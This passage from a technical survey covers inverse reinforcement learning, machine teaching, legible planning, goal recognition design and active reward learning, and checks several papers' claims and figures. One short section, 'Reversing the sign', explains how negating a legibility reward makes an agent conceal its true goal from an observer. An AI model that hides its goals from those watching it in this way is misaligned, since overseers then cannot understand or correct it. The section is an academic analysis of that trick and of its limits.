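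Their example involves making paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ and a staple $1-\theta$, and the robot considers every $\theta$ between 0 and 1 equally likely. The human first makes two items in any combination, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A human who ignores the robot makes two staples whenever $\theta$ is below 0.5. A robot that expects this and sees two staples does best, on average, to make 90 more. At $\theta=0.49$, that is a mistake:

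| Human makes | Human's part of the reward | Robot then makes | Robot's part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.9 | 46.92 |
| 1 of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.0 | 51.00 |

By making one of each, the human gives up 0.02 and gains 4.1 from the robot's better choice. This increases the total reward whenever $\theta$ lies between 41/92 and 51/92 (about 0.446 and 0.554). Averaged over all values of $\theta$, doing so in this range raises the total only from 69 to 69.27, because the expert's demonstration leads the robot to a worse choice only when the two items are worth nearly the same.

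Finding the best pair of policies is easier here than in most two-agent problems with private information. The human's only private information is $\theta$, so the robot only needs to track the current state and its belief about $\theta$, not the whole history. But the solution assumes that the human and robot can agree in advance on what each action will mean.

For larger problems, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use an approximation. The robot runs maximum-entropy IRL, which matches feature totals, so the human picks the demonstration $\rho$ that maximises

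$$\theta^\top\phi(\rho)-\eta\,\lVert\phi_\theta-\phi(\rho)\rVert^2,$$

where $\phi(\rho)$ is the demonstration's feature totals, $\phi_\theta$ is the totals the robot would expect from someone with reward $\theta$, and $\eta$ sets how much reward the human will give up to be understood.

They tested this on a grid with several areas of high and low reward. An expert walked straight to the best area and stayed there, so the robot learned where that area was and little else. The instructive demonstration also visited the second-best area. Across 500 random rewards, the robot did better after instructive demonstrations on three measures: the reward it lost by acting on its inference, the error in the inferred reward, and the divergence between the behaviour that the inferred and true rewards would produce. The humans were simulated and knew exactly how the robot would interpret their demonstrations.

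The robot also did best when it expected the human's actions to be moderately noisy. A robot that expects random actions learns nothing from them, and one that expects perfect actions can't distinguish between the many rewards that share an optimal route.

### The fewest demonstrations that fix a policy

Machine teaching is the study of choosing training examples for a known learning algorithm. Brown and Niekum (2019), in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask how few demonstrations a teacher needs if the learner only has to find a reward with the right optimal policy. The reward is a weighted sum of features, $R(s)=w^\top\phi(s)$. Let $\mu(s,a)$ be the expected discounted feature totals after taking $a$ in $s$ and then following the optimal policy. If the teacher takes $a$ in $s$, the learner can conclude that

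$$w^\top\big(\mu(s,a)-\mu(s,b)\big)\ge0\quad\text{for every other action } b.$$

Each inequality restricts the possible weights to a half-space, the region on one side of a flat boundary. If the teacher demonstrated the optimal action everywhere, the intersection of these half-spaces would be exactly the set of weights for which the teacher's policy is optimal. The teacher looks for the smallest set of demonstrations that gives the same intersection.

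Brown and Niekum's example is a grid of two rows and three columns. The exit is at the top left, the square next to it is grey, and the other squares, including the exit, are white. Let $w_W$ and $w_G$ be the weights of white and grey squares, with true values of $-1$ and $-3$, and let $\gamma=0.9$.

Suppose the teacher starts at the bottom middle, moves left and then up to the exit. A route through the grey square would have been just as short, so the learner concludes that $w_G\le w_W$. The teacher also didn't linger, so $w_W\le0$.

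Now suppose the teacher starts at the top right. The short route leads through the grey square, but the teacher goes down and around, which takes two more steps. Leaving out the starting square, which both routes share, this shows that

$$(\gamma+\gamma^2+\gamma^3+\gamma^4)\,w_W\ge\gamma w_G+\gamma^2w_W,\qquad\text{so}\qquad w_G\le(1+\gamma^2+\gamma^3)\,w_W=2.539\,w_W.$$

The second route passes through the bottom middle, so it also provides all the information in the first demonstration. If we draw the weights as directions from the origin, those consistent with the first demonstration form a wedge of 45 degrees, and those consistent with the second form a wedge of 21.5 degrees. The weights that only the second demonstration rules out lead to the wrong route from the top right. A learner that saw only the first demonstration might choose weights of $-1$ and $-2$, cut through the grey square,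 and incur a true discounted cost of 4.51 instead of 4.10.

Brown and Niekum's claim that any non-constant reward in the final wedge gives the learner a perfect policy fails at the wedge's edges. With weights of 0 and $-1$, the teacher's route is optimal, but so is wandering over white squares forever. The learner has to choose a reward strictly inside the wedge or break ties as the teacher would.

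### Checking the guarantee

Each demonstration covers some of the half-spaces that define the teacher's policy, and the teacher wants to cover all of them with as few demonstrations as possible, which is the set-cover problem. Brown and Niekum's algorithm, Set Cover Optimal Teaching (SCOT), removes redundant half-spaces and then repeatedly picks the demonstration that covers the most remaining ones. They state that SCOT is a $(1-1/e)$-approximation to the minimum number of demonstrations, but that factor applies to maximum coverage, the problem of covering as many half-spaces as possible with a fixed number of demonstrations.

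Suppose $k$ demonstrations could cover all $m$ half-spaces. At any point, those $k$ together cover whatever remains, so at least one of them covers a share of $1/k$ or more. The greedy choice does at least as well. After $t$ choices, the number still uncovered is therefore at most

$$m\Big(1-\frac1k\Big)^t<m\,e^{-t/k}.$$

After $k$ choices, the remaining share is less than $1/e$, so a greedy teacher with a fixed number of demonstrations covers at least $1-1/e$, or 63%, of what the best teacher could. To cover everything, the teacher must continue until fewer than one half-space remains, which takes at most $k\ln m$ choices, rounded up. The number of demonstrations can therefore exceed the minimum by a factor that grows with the logarithm of $m$.

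A small set-cover problem shows that the stated bound can't be right. Two sets split 30 items into halves of 15. Four other sets, which don't overlap one another, cover 16, 8, 4 and 2 items, each taking equally from the two halves. The greedy method picks these four sets, twice the minimum of two, but an approximation factor of $1-1/e$ would allow at most 1.58 times the minimum.

SCOT still worked much better than the earlier method it was meant to replace, which picks demonstrations to shrink the estimated volume of the remaining rewards. On 20 random grids with eight features, SCOT used 17.2 demonstrated actions on average and left learners with the wrong action in 0.7% of states. The volume method, with ten million samples, stopped after 8.5 actions and left 18.6% wrong. It took nearly three hours per grid, compared with one second for SCOT. The volume method can also stop too early when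 the teacher demonstrates two equally good actions in the same state, because the remaining rewards then lie on a flat surface with no volume, even if there is more to teach.

A learner can infer more from the same demonstrations if it assumes that a teacher chose them. Brown and Niekum's second algorithm favours rewards under which the demonstrations would be both optimal and well chosen, so it rates a reward as less likely if a good teacher would have shown something else to teach it. In a simulated ball-sorting task with 50 random rewards, this learner needed fewer demonstrations than one that did not assume the demonstrations were chosen to teach. The advantage depends on the teacher choosing well.

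### Adapting to what the learner does

SCOT picks all its demonstrations in advance, whereas a driving instructor would watch the student first and then work on the mistakes. *Interactive Teaching Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kamalaruban, Devidze and colleagues, 2019) studies a soft-optimal learner that receives one demonstration at a time. After each one, the learner takes a single feature-matching step, adjusting its reward weights based on the difference between the demonstration's feature totals and those of its own policy.

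A teacher that knows this rule and the learner's weights can pick the demonstration that brings the weights closest to a target. Kamalaruban and colleagues prove that the learner then comes within $\epsilon$ of the teacher's return after a number of demonstrations proportional to $\log(1/\epsilon)$. The proof assumes that some demonstration always moves the weights in nearly the right direction. The allowed error in that movement shrinks with the fourth power of $\epsilon$, so halving $\epsilon$ makes it 16 times smaller. A fixed set of real demonstrations won't meet this condition for very small $\epsilon$.

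Their more practical teacher doesn't know how the learner updates. It tests the learner regularly and demonstrates the task on which the learner's return differs most from the teacher's. In a driving simulator with 40 short roads, both teachers taught much faster than one that demonstrated at random. The practical teacher failed, however, when the learner could not represent the goal, which was to use a reserved lane except when police were present. A learner with a linear reward can't express that exception. The teacher kept demonstrating a task the learner could not learn, and the learner ended up worse overall than with random demonstrations.

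Testing the learner from every starting point is expensive. Zayanov, Melo and Lopes (2023), in *Interactively Teaching an Inverse Reinforcement Learner with Limited Feedback*, let the teacher see just one of the learner's trajectories per round. The teacher picks a starting state where its picture of the learner could be badly wrong, watches one attempt, and updates its estimate $\hat\pi_L$ of the learner's policy. It then shows the demonstration with the largest ratio

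$$\prod_t\frac{\pi^*(a_t\mid s_t)}{\hat\pi_L(a_t\mid s_t)},$$

where $\pi^*$ is the target policy. The logarithm of this ratio is how strongly the demonstration would persuade an observer that it came from the target policy and not from the learner, so the teacher shows the behaviour that most clearly sets the two apart.

The table gives the average number of rounds before the learner's return came within a given distance of the optimum, over 16 runs in a similar driving simulator.

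| Teacher | Within 2 | Within 1 | Within 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random demonstrations | 16 | 36 | 96 |
| Standard inference methods | 31 | 54 | 102 |
| Adapted inference, random tests | 13 | 25 | 49 |
| Adapted inference, chosen tests | 8 | 19 | 46 |
| Full knowledge of the learner's policy | 5 | 11 | 27 |

The standard methods did worse than random because they assume all the learner's attempts come from one fixed policy. The adapted methods give recent attempts more weight. Choosing the tests helped most at the start, and by the strictest threshold it saved only three rounds. Zayanov and colleagues left SCOT out of the comparison because earlier work had found it no better than random demonstrations in this environment. SCOT doesn't specify an order for its demonstrations, which matters for a learner that processes them one by one.

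### Learners with preferences of their own

A learner may understand a demonstration and still be unwilling or unable to copy it. Tschiatschek, Ghosh and colleagues, in *Learner-aware Teaching* (2019), give the example of a robot that teaches a vegetarian to roast a chicken. They write the teacher's choice as a bilevel problem:

$$\max_{\pi_T}\;J(\pi_L)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \pi_L\in\arg\max_\pi\;\text{IRL}\big(\pi,\mu(\pi_T)\big).$$

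The teacher chooses a policy $\pi_T$ to demonstrate, and the learner fits its own policy $\pi_L$ to the demonstrated feature totals $\mu(\pi_T)$ while respecting its preferences. $J$ is the true expected return. This problem has the same form as the payment problem, with demonstrations in place of payments and return in place of information.

In one test, stars are worth 1, plus signs 0.9 and dots 0.2. Some learners avoid coloured squares, which lie near the stars and the plus signs. If the teacher ignores this preference, it demonstrates walking to a star, and a learner that avoids the squares earns almost no reward.

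| What the learner avoids | Return after ordinary teaching | Return after learner-aware teaching |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.99 | 8.00 |
| Squares near the stars | 0.01 | 7.20 |
| A wider area around the stars, and some squares by the plus signs | 0.01 | 4.86 |
| More squares around the plus signs | 0.01 | 3.15 |
| A still wider area around the plus signs | 0.00 | 1.30 |

If the teacher doesn't know the learner's preferences, it can adjust its demonstrations after seeing how the learner responds. In a related test with strict limits on the learner, the learner reached a return of 7.64 with the best adaptive method, 7.62 with a teacher that knew the limits, and 3.94 with a teacher that ignored them.

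Learner-aware teaching improves the learner's behaviour, but it can mislead an observer. A teacher that walks to a plus sign because the learner would refuse to visit a star seems to value plus signs more than stars. Anyone who applied ordinary IRL to those demonstrations would infer the wrong reward for the teacher.

### Showing people what a robot optimises

The learner in these studies runs a known algorithm, but Huang, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives*, chose demonstrations for people. They wanted passengers to predict how a simulated self-driving car would trade safety against speed. The car always drove optimally for its objective $\theta^*$, and their algorithm chose from 21,216 traffic situations those in which the car's driving would most raise the viewer's belief in $\theta^*$. For example, the way the car merges in front of another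 car reveals a lot about this trade-off, which is almost impossible to see on an empty road.

Which examples to show depends on how people draw conclusions from them. A viewer who reasons exactly rules out every objective under which the observed route is even slightly suboptimal, so a single example can be enough. Huang and colleagues compared this model with several approximate ones, in which the viewer either kept every objective whose best route was close to the observed one, or believed less in an objective the further its best route was from the observed one. They measured distance by the lost reward, the physical gap between the routes, or whether the car used the same general strategy, such as merging in front.

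They recruited 191 people online and kept the 161 who passed an attention check. After watching the examples, participants saw six new situations and chose which of four routes the car would take. Their score combined correctness with confidence. The best approximate model, which kept objectives with physically similar routes, taught people better than the exact model ($p=0.025$). Most of the other approximate models did little better than the exact one.

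A second study compared situations chosen by the best model with eight chosen at random, and the difference was not significant ($p=0.23$). The answers suggested that people who had seen the car merge in front of others, but never behind them, tended to expect it always to merge in front. They did worse on that type of situation than people who had seen neither. The number of examples was unrelated to performance, but a count that went up when people had seen the right strategy and down when they had seen only its opposite correlated with performance at 0.83.

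Huang and colleagues then added examples until every strategy had appeared. The best model's examples now did significantly better than random examples ($p=0.049$), while random examples with the same coverage did not ($p=0.159$). This evidence is only suggestive, because they chose the model after comparing several on the same kind of test and, as they acknowledge, did not correct for multiple comparisons. They also report a marginal overall effect of coverage ($p=0.07$), but the test statistic they give, $F(1,107)=1.82$, corresponds to a $p$ of about 0.18.

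### Legibility as a reward

Choosing examples in advance requires a training session. An agent can also make its goal clear while it works. Legibility is how quickly and surely an observer can infer an agent's goal from part of its behaviour, and it can serve as a reward. Faria, Melo and Paiva (2025), in *Teammates, Am I Clear?*, use a formula from their earlier work that pays an agent of type $i$ the observer's belief in its true type after each action:

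$$r_{\text{leg}}^{\,i}(s,a)=p(i\mid s,a)=\frac{p(i)\,\pi_i^*(a\mid s)}{\sum_jp(j)\,\pi_j^*(a\mid s)}.$$

The policies $\pi_j^*$ describe how the observer expects each type to behave, so the legible rewards at the fork are the observer's beliefs after a single turn. With no payment, type 1 receives 0.566 for going left and 0.150 for going right, and type 2 receives 0.434 for left and 0.850 for right.

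An agent that maximises only this reward goes left if it is type 1 and right if it is type 2. After one visit, the observer assigns the true type an average probability of 0.708, up from 0.546 under ordinary soft-optimal behaviour. But type 2 values left at 1 and right at 0, so it gives up a reward of 1 by going right. If a type 2 agent instead maximises its own reward plus $\beta$ times the legible reward, it goes right only when $\beta$ exceeds about 2.4.

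A public payment is the same for every type, but an agent knows its own type and can reward itself accordingly. The two methods also work together. If the teacher pays 2, type 2 already gains more by going right, so it gives up nothing to be legible.

When goals are equally likely, Faria and colleagues drop the denominator from the formula. This changes the result because the denominator depends on the action. Type 2 would then receive 0.731 for left and 0.269 for right, so it would go left, like type 1. The simplified reward favours the action that is most typical of the agent's goal, even if it is just as typical of every other goal.

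The formula has two further limits. It scores each action as if the observer had seen none of the earlier ones. And because the reward is always positive, an agent whose episode ends at the goal may collect more reward by taking longer to get there.

### Legible leaders in teams

Faria and colleagues tested legibility in simulated teams with a leader that knew the order of the targets and a follower that had to infer it. In the first task, there were six pieces of food, and both teammates had to reach a piece to collect it. They ran 250 trials per condition on each of seven grids. Teams with a legible leader finished significantly sooner on five grids and about equally fast on the other two. With a legible leader, the follower identified the next target about half a step to one step earlier on grids of up to 8 by 8 squares, and 8 to 17 steps earlier on the larger ones.

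In the second task, two hunters chased seven prey that moved away from them. A legible leader cut the average time from about 113 steps to 90 on a 10-by-10 grid, but made no difference on the two larger grids. Faria and colleagues suggest that a leader that takes a detour to show its target gives the prey time to escape or cluster. They propose switching between legible and direct behaviour as the situation changes. The followers in both tasks were programs that used Bayesian inference, so the results don't show how well people would infer a legible leader's goal.

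### Planning for an observer with a limited view

An agent that knows what the observer can see may choose its route accordingly. In *Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability*, Lepers, Thomas and Buffet (2025) give the agent a reward that depends on the observer's current belief. The observer receives only partial signals and updates its belief as in a hidden Markov model. The agent sees everything, including those signals, so it can work out what the observer believes.

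The agent then plans over pairs of the true state and the observer's belief. Unlike the legible reward above, this takes past evidence into account, so an agent that has already made its goal clear has less reason to take another detour. For legibility, Lepers and colleagues use as the reward the negative distance between the observer's belief and certainty about the true goal. The planning problem is hard because there are infinitely many possible beliefs, and the value of a situation can jump after a tiny change in belief.

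If the camera at the fork records the wrong direction 10% of the time, a type 2 agent raises the observer's expected belief in its type from 0.468 to 0.670 by going right instead of left. This is about half the gain with a perfect camera, so the agent needs a larger $\beta$, above about 4.9, before it gives up its preferred path.

The same framework can also describe predictability, where an agent tries to make its next action easy to guess, and explicability, where it tries to avoid looking as if it were acting at random. Both aims can conflict with legibility. For example, type 2 is more predictable at the fork if it goes left, but both types usually go left, so this choice reveals little about its type.

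### Legible plans from ordinary planners

Legible planning doesn't always need special software. Persiani and Hellström (2026), in *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners*, build the observer's belief from costs that any standard planning program can compute. For each possible goal $g$, the program finds the cheapest plan, with cost $c^*(g)$, and the cheapest plan that includes the actions $\pi$ seen so far, with cost $c(\pi,g)$. The observer's belief in $g$ is then proportional to

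$$p(g)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{1}{\tau}\,\frac{c^*(g)}{c(\pi,g)}\Big).$$

A goal becomes less probable when the observed actions would be an inefficient way to reach it. In the small airport from the goal-recognition example, walking straight up at first fits either gate. If the passenger steps left instead, the route to the left gate still takes six steps, but the route to the right gate would take eight. At a temperature of 0.1, the belief in the left gate rises from 0.5 to 0.924. Both routes to the left gate are equally short, so stepping left first reveals the goal without adding any steps.

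Persiani and Hellström found that more legible plans were generally less efficient, and that some planning problems allowed much less legibility than others. They needed an extra term to keep plans from becoming too inefficient. They also point out that the agent has to plan with the observer's model of the agent, which may differ from the agent's own. For example, an observer who doesn't know that a shorter route exists learns nothing from a detour.

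### Reversing the sign

Rewarding an agent for raising the observer's belief in its true goal makes it legible, while reversing the sign of that reward makes it conceal the goal. At the fork with no payment, the reversed reward sends type 1 right and type 2 left, so each type does what the observer would take as evidence for the other. Type 2 loses no reward by concealing its goal, because it prefers left anyway. Type 1 loses 3, so it goes right only if the weight on concealment exceeds about 7.2.

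This fools only an observer who expects ordinary behaviour. An observer who knows that the sign has been reversed can swap the two conclusions and identify the type with certainty. Such an observer learns nothing only if the types behave identically, for example by both going left.

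## Choosing environments and questions instead of payments

An observer can choose the environment an agent acts in, or ask it questions, instead of waiting for revealing actions or rewarding them. The agent's reward stays the same, and the outer problem is to find the most informative environment or question. In most of this work, one party is both teacher and observer.

### Environments where the best guess could fail

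Kleine Buening and colleagues let the observer pick a new environment after each round of demonstrations. They score an environment by its Bayesian regret, which is the reward the observer would expect to lose there if it had to act on its current belief. Let $p(R)$ be that belief, $V^\pi_{R,T}$ the return of policy $\pi$ under reward $R$ in environment $T$, and $V^*_{R,T}$ the best possible return. The observer chooses

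$$\max_T\;\min_\pi\;\sum_R p(R)\big[V^*_{R,T}-V^\pi_{R,T}\big].$$

Returns are linear in the reward, so the best policy for the average reward solves the inner problem.

In an example from slides by Kleine Buening and colleagues, the observer assigns probability 0.3 to one reward and 0.7 to another. In the first maze, the same route is best under both rewards, so the regret is zero. In the second, the less likely reward puts the goal 12 steps away, where the observer's best-guess policy never goes. With $\gamma=0.9$, the regret is $0.3\times0.9^{12}=0.085$ (the figure in the slides is 0.06). The observer picks the second maze because its regret is higher.

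If the regret is zero in every available environment, the average reward produces an optimal policy in all of them, but the observer may still not know the true reward. For example, suppose types 1 and 3 from the fork with a room behind the left path also both value going right at 2. The left path reaches the room with probability $x$, so type 1 values left at 3 and type 3 values it at $3x$. The observer considers the types equally likely, and the temperature is 1.

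| Chance of reaching the room | Regret | Information from one visit (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.014 |
| 1/3 | 0.5 | 0.160 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.300 |

At $x=0.8$ the types behave differently, but left is best for both, so the regret is zero. Regret is also the same in the last two rows, although the final one is almost twice as informative. Kleine Buening and colleagues deliberately accept the first consequence, because they don't want to use demonstrations to resolve uncertainty that would never change a decision.

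Their first algorithm, ED-BIRL, samples rewards from the observer's belief and searches for the environment with the highest regret. In the three-goal maze from earlier, it found every goal in three rounds of two demonstrations each, while randomly generated mazes did not reveal them all in as many rounds. In a second layout, eight rounds of random mazes missed at least one goal because the learner's best route usually led to the same goal.

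Sampling rewards is too slow for large problems, so a second algorithm, ED-AIRL, uses adversarial IRL, which trains a network to distinguish the learner's trajectories from imitations and extracts a reward from that network. The version for several environments fits one shared reward plus a separate shaping term for each environment. The observer uses the rewards inferred separately from each environment in place of a belief.

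Kleine Buening and colleagues tested ED-AIRL on a continuous maze and three simulated robots. The observer chose 5 of 20 environments (10 in the maze), and every method saw 50 demonstrations in total. They then trained new policies on the inferred reward in 10 unseen environments. A score of 0 matches random behaviour and 100 matches the expert.

| Task | Chosen environments | Random environments | One environment | Copying actions from one environment |
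|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 71 | 53 | 52 | 22 |
| Hopper | 52 | 56 | 34 | −6 |
| HalfCheetah | 35 | 40 | 16 | −14 |
| Swimmer | 69 | 53 | 44 | 130 |

On Hopper and HalfCheetah, the benefit came from using several environments, since choosing them carefully did no better than picking at random. Careful choice seems to have helped in the maze and on Swimmer, although the Swimmer scores varied a lot between runs. On Swimmer, copying the expert's actions beat every method that inferred a reward.

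Choosing environments carefully also requires extra computation. In each round, the observer has to compare the current best guess with every earlier estimate in every candidate environment, so the number of policies to train grows with the square of the number of rounds. Five rounds took between half a day and a day on one machine.

### Environments that fill gaps in the reward

Regret gives no guarantee on how many demonstrations the observer needs. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove one for soft-optimal learners whose reward is a weighted sum of known features. They measure what an environment can reveal by the curvature of the learner's optimal value:

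$$H_T(\theta)=\nabla^2_\theta V^*_T(\theta),$$

where $\theta$ are the reward weights. The curvature in a given direction measures how strongly the learner's policy responds when the weights move that way. If it is zero, no number of demonstrations in that environment will help.

At the fork with the room, let the two weights be the rewards for turning left and for leaving the room. Going left collects $f=(1,\,0.9x)$ of these features on average, and at temperature 1 the curvature is $\pi(\text{left})\,\pi(\text{right})\,ff^\top$. In the direction $(0.9,-1)$, the shaping term that separates types 1 and 3, the curvature is zero at $x=1$ and positive at $x=0$. Demonstrations at $x=0$ therefore provide information about the difference between these types that demonstrations in the first environment can't.

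Let $H_k$ be the sum of the curvatures from the first $k$ rounds. The observer's next environment is the one with the largest

$$g_k(T)=\max_v\frac{v^\top H_T\,v}{v^\top H_k\,v},$$

which is high when $T$ would reveal a lot in some direction $v$ that earlier rounds have barely covered. The curvature depends on the unknown reward, so the observer first visits all the environments in turn until its estimate is good enough to use in the formula.

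Villin and colleagues show that the reward the learner would lose by following the observer's policy in $T$ is at most $g_k(T)$ times a term that measures the remaining error. After the first phase, this loss falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. The rate depends on how many directions the environments can identify, but not on the number of environments. The guarantee also covers new environments, but some error remains if they depend on directions that none of the available environments reveal.

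They tested the method on random problems with 20 states and 10 training environments, some of them much more distinctive than others. After 100 demonstrations, they measured the worst loss over 1,000 unseen environments. It was 0.136 for the method with its first phase, 0.165 for the regret-based choice, 0.196 for taking each environment in turn and 0.244 for staying in one. The method did better still without its first phase, at 0.126, but the theorem doesn't cover that version. When all the environments differed from each other about equally, the choice of environment hardly mattered.

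In a second test with 100 mazes, the version without the first phase needed 20 demonstrations to do as well as visiting the mazes in turn did with 100. It often chose mazes in which the learner couldn't reach any goal. Such mazes can be informative, because a soft-optimal learner that wanders evenly around one shows that the squares it can reach are worth the same. This helps only an observer who doesn't already know it. Kleine Buening and colleagues regard unsolvable mazes as uninformative, and their regret criterion tends not to select them.

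The newer method also needs less computation, because it reuses the policies that the observer already computes when inferring the reward. Villin and colleagues calculate that choosing among 100 mazes by regret would require solving on the order of 2,000 extra planning problems at round 20. Their experiments all use environments small enough to list every state, so they don't show whether the advantage carries over to simulated robots.

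### Maps that show goals early

Goal recognition design changes a map so that anyone travelling through it reveals their destination sooner. The observer usually knows the possible goals but can't choose the route. Keren and colleagues remove actions, for example by putting up a barrier, to reduce the worst-case distinctiveness (wcd), which is the longest stretch a learner can travel without revealing its goal. A tutorial by Keren and a colleague adds the condition that the redesign shouldn't lengthen the learner's best route.

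The basic search tries each removal on its own, then every pair, and so on until the wcd reaches zero or the options run out. This soon becomes impractical, since an open 13-by-13 grid with one start and two goals has about 990 million ways to block five squares. Pozanco and colleagues shorten the search by first computing the good plans for every goal and then trying only removals that affect them. They also use the search for the opposite purpose, removing four actions from the small airport so that every passenger has to walk four steps before revealing their gate.

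Kasumba and colleagues replace most of the calculation with a neural network. They generate 150,000 random maps, compute the wcd of each under a chosen model of behaviour, and train the network to predict it from the map. The network is differentiable, so they can look for edits that lower

$$\widehat{\text{wcd}}(m')+\sum_i\lambda_i\big(c_i(m,m')-B_i\big),$$

where $m$ is the original map, $m'$ the edited one, $c_i$ the cost of edits of type $i$, and $B_i$ their budget. A square is either blocked or open, so the search can't follow the gradient in small steps. It changes the square for which the gradient predicts the largest improvement, moves to the next-best square if that edit is invalid, and repeats. The weights $\lambda_i$ control the amount spent only indirectly, so the designer has to try several values to meet a particular budget.

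On 6-by-6 grids with up to 19 edits, the gradient search took about 0.2 seconds per map, compared with 2 seconds for an exhaustive search, and reduced the wcd by a similar amount. On 13-by-13 grids, neither the exhaustive search nor Keren and colleagues' pruned version finished any map within an hour. The gradient search reduced the wcd more than a greedy search that tried each possible edit in turn. With large budgets it was also at least three times as fast, even when the greedy search used the same network. These times exclude generating the training maps and fitting the network, which is worthwhile only if the designer has many maps to edit.

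The method can use any model that predicts a route, including one that learns from people. Kasumba and colleagues recruited 200 online workers to walk to goals on 6-by-6 grids and trained a network on about 70,000 moves by 160 of them. This network, the learned model mentioned earlier, predicted the moves of 20 other workers better than a shortest-path model did. It predicts only one route to each goal, so the resulting "worst case" no longer covers all the routes people might take.

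A second study with 200 workers compared four versions of 30 maps, which were the original, one from a greedy search, one from the gradient search with the shortest-path model, and one from the gradient search with the learned model. Each edited map could have up to 20 changes. Walkers with different goals shared the fewest opening moves on the maps designed with the learned model. A Bayesian observer who saw only the first part of a route also guessed the goal most accurately on those maps.

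The count of shared moves is stronger evidence than the Bayesian observer's results, because the observer used the same learned model as the designer and so had an advantage on maps made to suit that model. Workers also saw only their own goal, and the other goal appeared to them as a blocked square, so they could not try to signal or hide where they were going, as they could on real maps. Twenty changes is a lot for a grid of 36 squares, and the objective limits the number of changes but does not penalize making people walk longer routes.

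### Where a demonstration should start

An observer that can't change the environment may still be able to choose where the learner starts, for example by asking a driver to begin at a particular junction. Bajgar and colleagues choose the starting point with the highest expected information gain about the reward.

Estimating this gain for every possible start requires many simulated demonstrations. Bayesian optimisation, which spends more of the simulations on starts that look promising or remain uncertain, matched the results of spreading them evenly while using about half as many. Choosing the next start took 6 to 7 seconds on small grids, while updating the observer's belief about the reward took about 20 seconds.

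The observer learned more from a whole trajectory than from the learner's action in a single state, but it learned still more when it could ask about as many separate states as the trajectory contained. A long demonstration is therefore better only if it takes the learner less effort than answering that many separate questions, as it probably would for a driver.

In their later paper, Bajgar and colleagues prove that choosing starts by PAC-EIG, the information about mistakes in the observer's own policy, eventually produces a reliable policy. Suppose no policy yet has a probability of at least $1-\delta$ of coming within $\varepsilon$ of the best return. Then in some state, the chance that the observer's chosen action is seriously wrong is at least $\delta/|S|$. The learner would act differently there depending on whether the action is wrong, so watching it must yield some minimum amount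 of information. The observer's initial uncertainty is finite, so this can happen only a limited number of times. The expected number of demonstrations is at most

$$\frac{4h\,|A|^2(|A|-1)^3|S|}{\delta\,\big(1-e^{-\beta(1-\gamma)\varepsilon}\big)^2},$$

where $h$ is the largest possible initial uncertainty and $\beta$ is the inverse of the learner's temperature.

The bound is far too loose to plan with. For 100 states, 4 actions, $\gamma=0.9$, $\beta=4$ and $\varepsilon=\delta=0.1$, it comes to about 1.5 trillion demonstrations. In a 10-by-10 grid with two possible starting squares, the method reached the same $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ within 50 single-state questions. That version weighted each mistake by how often the observer's policy would visit the state. Without the weights, it did no better than choosing questions to learn the reward. When every square was an equally likely start,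 the two criteria and an older rule of asking about the states with the highest risk of a large loss all performed about the same.

These methods need a distribution over rewards or action values, and the sampling algorithms that provide it don't scale well beyond small grids. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) fits an approximate distribution instead. In small grids, questions chosen using this approximation were almost as useful as those chosen by sampling. In Lunar Lander, a simulated landing task with continuous states, the observer chose among 100 starting states and saw 10 steps from each one it picked. The observer did much better with these chosen starting states than with random ones.

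### Asking for a choice between rewards

In *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues let the observer ask for ratings or comparisons instead of demonstrations. The observer first finds two plausibly optimal policies whose difference in return is the most uncertain, then asks the question that would reveal most about that difference. In their example, a robot collecting food can take one of two good routes. Both pass a cherry, neither passes a pear, and they differ only in whether the robot collects an apple or corn. The robot therefore needs to ask about the apple and the corn, but not about the cherry or the pear.

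The observer can also learn from rewards that people write. Inverse reward design, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2017, assumes that a designer writes a reward that works in the environment they have in mind, though it may fail elsewhere. The written reward is therefore evidence about the true one, just as behaviour is. If $w$ are the weights the designer chose and $r$ is the true reward, the model is

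$$P(w\mid r)\propto\exp\Big(\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\rho\sim\pi(w)}\big[r(\rho)\big]\Big),$$

where $\pi(w)$ is the behaviour that $w$ produces, $r(\rho)$ is the true total reward of trajectory $\rho$, and $\beta$ measures how reliably the designer picks a good option.

Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018), in *Active Inverse Reward Design*, point out that a finished reward reveals only which behaviour the designer likes best. In their example, Alice adjusts the reward of a flight-booking assistant until it picks a nonstop flight for 7 dollars, but forgets to penalise overnight flights because the assistant never picks a bad one. To find out what she thinks of them, the observer offers her two rewards. One would lead the assistant to book an overnight flight for 6 dollars and the other a daytime flight for 8 dollars. She wants neither flight, but she chooses the second reward, which shows that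 she would pay more to avoid flying overnight.

Comparisons of this kind can reveal a complete ranking. With 10 candidate rewards and a perfectly reliable designer, asking for the best one has 10 possible answers, while asking about pairs can distinguish 3.6 million orderings. The observer chooses the set of candidates $C$ that maximises the mutual information between the true reward and the answer,

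$$I(C)=H(w\mid C)-\mathbb{E}_r\big[H(w\mid C,r)\big].$$

The second term removes uncertainty caused by the designer's unreliability. Checking every set of 5 from a pool of 100 would take about 75 million evaluations, so Mindermann and colleagues add one candidate at a time, which takes about 500 evaluations. In their tests, this method worked as well as picking the best of 10,000 random sets.

### Gradients through the planner

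Large sets of unrelated rewards are hard to compare, so Mindermann and colleagues also designed a simpler question. The observer fixes most of the weights and asks the designer to set the remaining one, two or three. The observer chooses which weights to leave free one at a time, and it can improve the values $v$ of the fixed weights by following a gradient.

The designer's possible settings form a list of candidates. Let $u_j(r)$ be $\beta$ times the expected true reward of the behaviour that candidate $j$ produces, and let $P(j\mid r)$ be the probability that the designer picks it. Differentiating the mutual information gives

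$$\frac{\partial I}{\partial v}=\mathbb{E}_r\Big[\sum_jP(j\mid r)\,\log\frac{P(j\mid r)}{P(j)}\Big(\frac{\partial u_j}{\partial v}-\sum_kP(k\mid r)\,\frac{\partial u_k}{\partial v}\Big)\Big].$$

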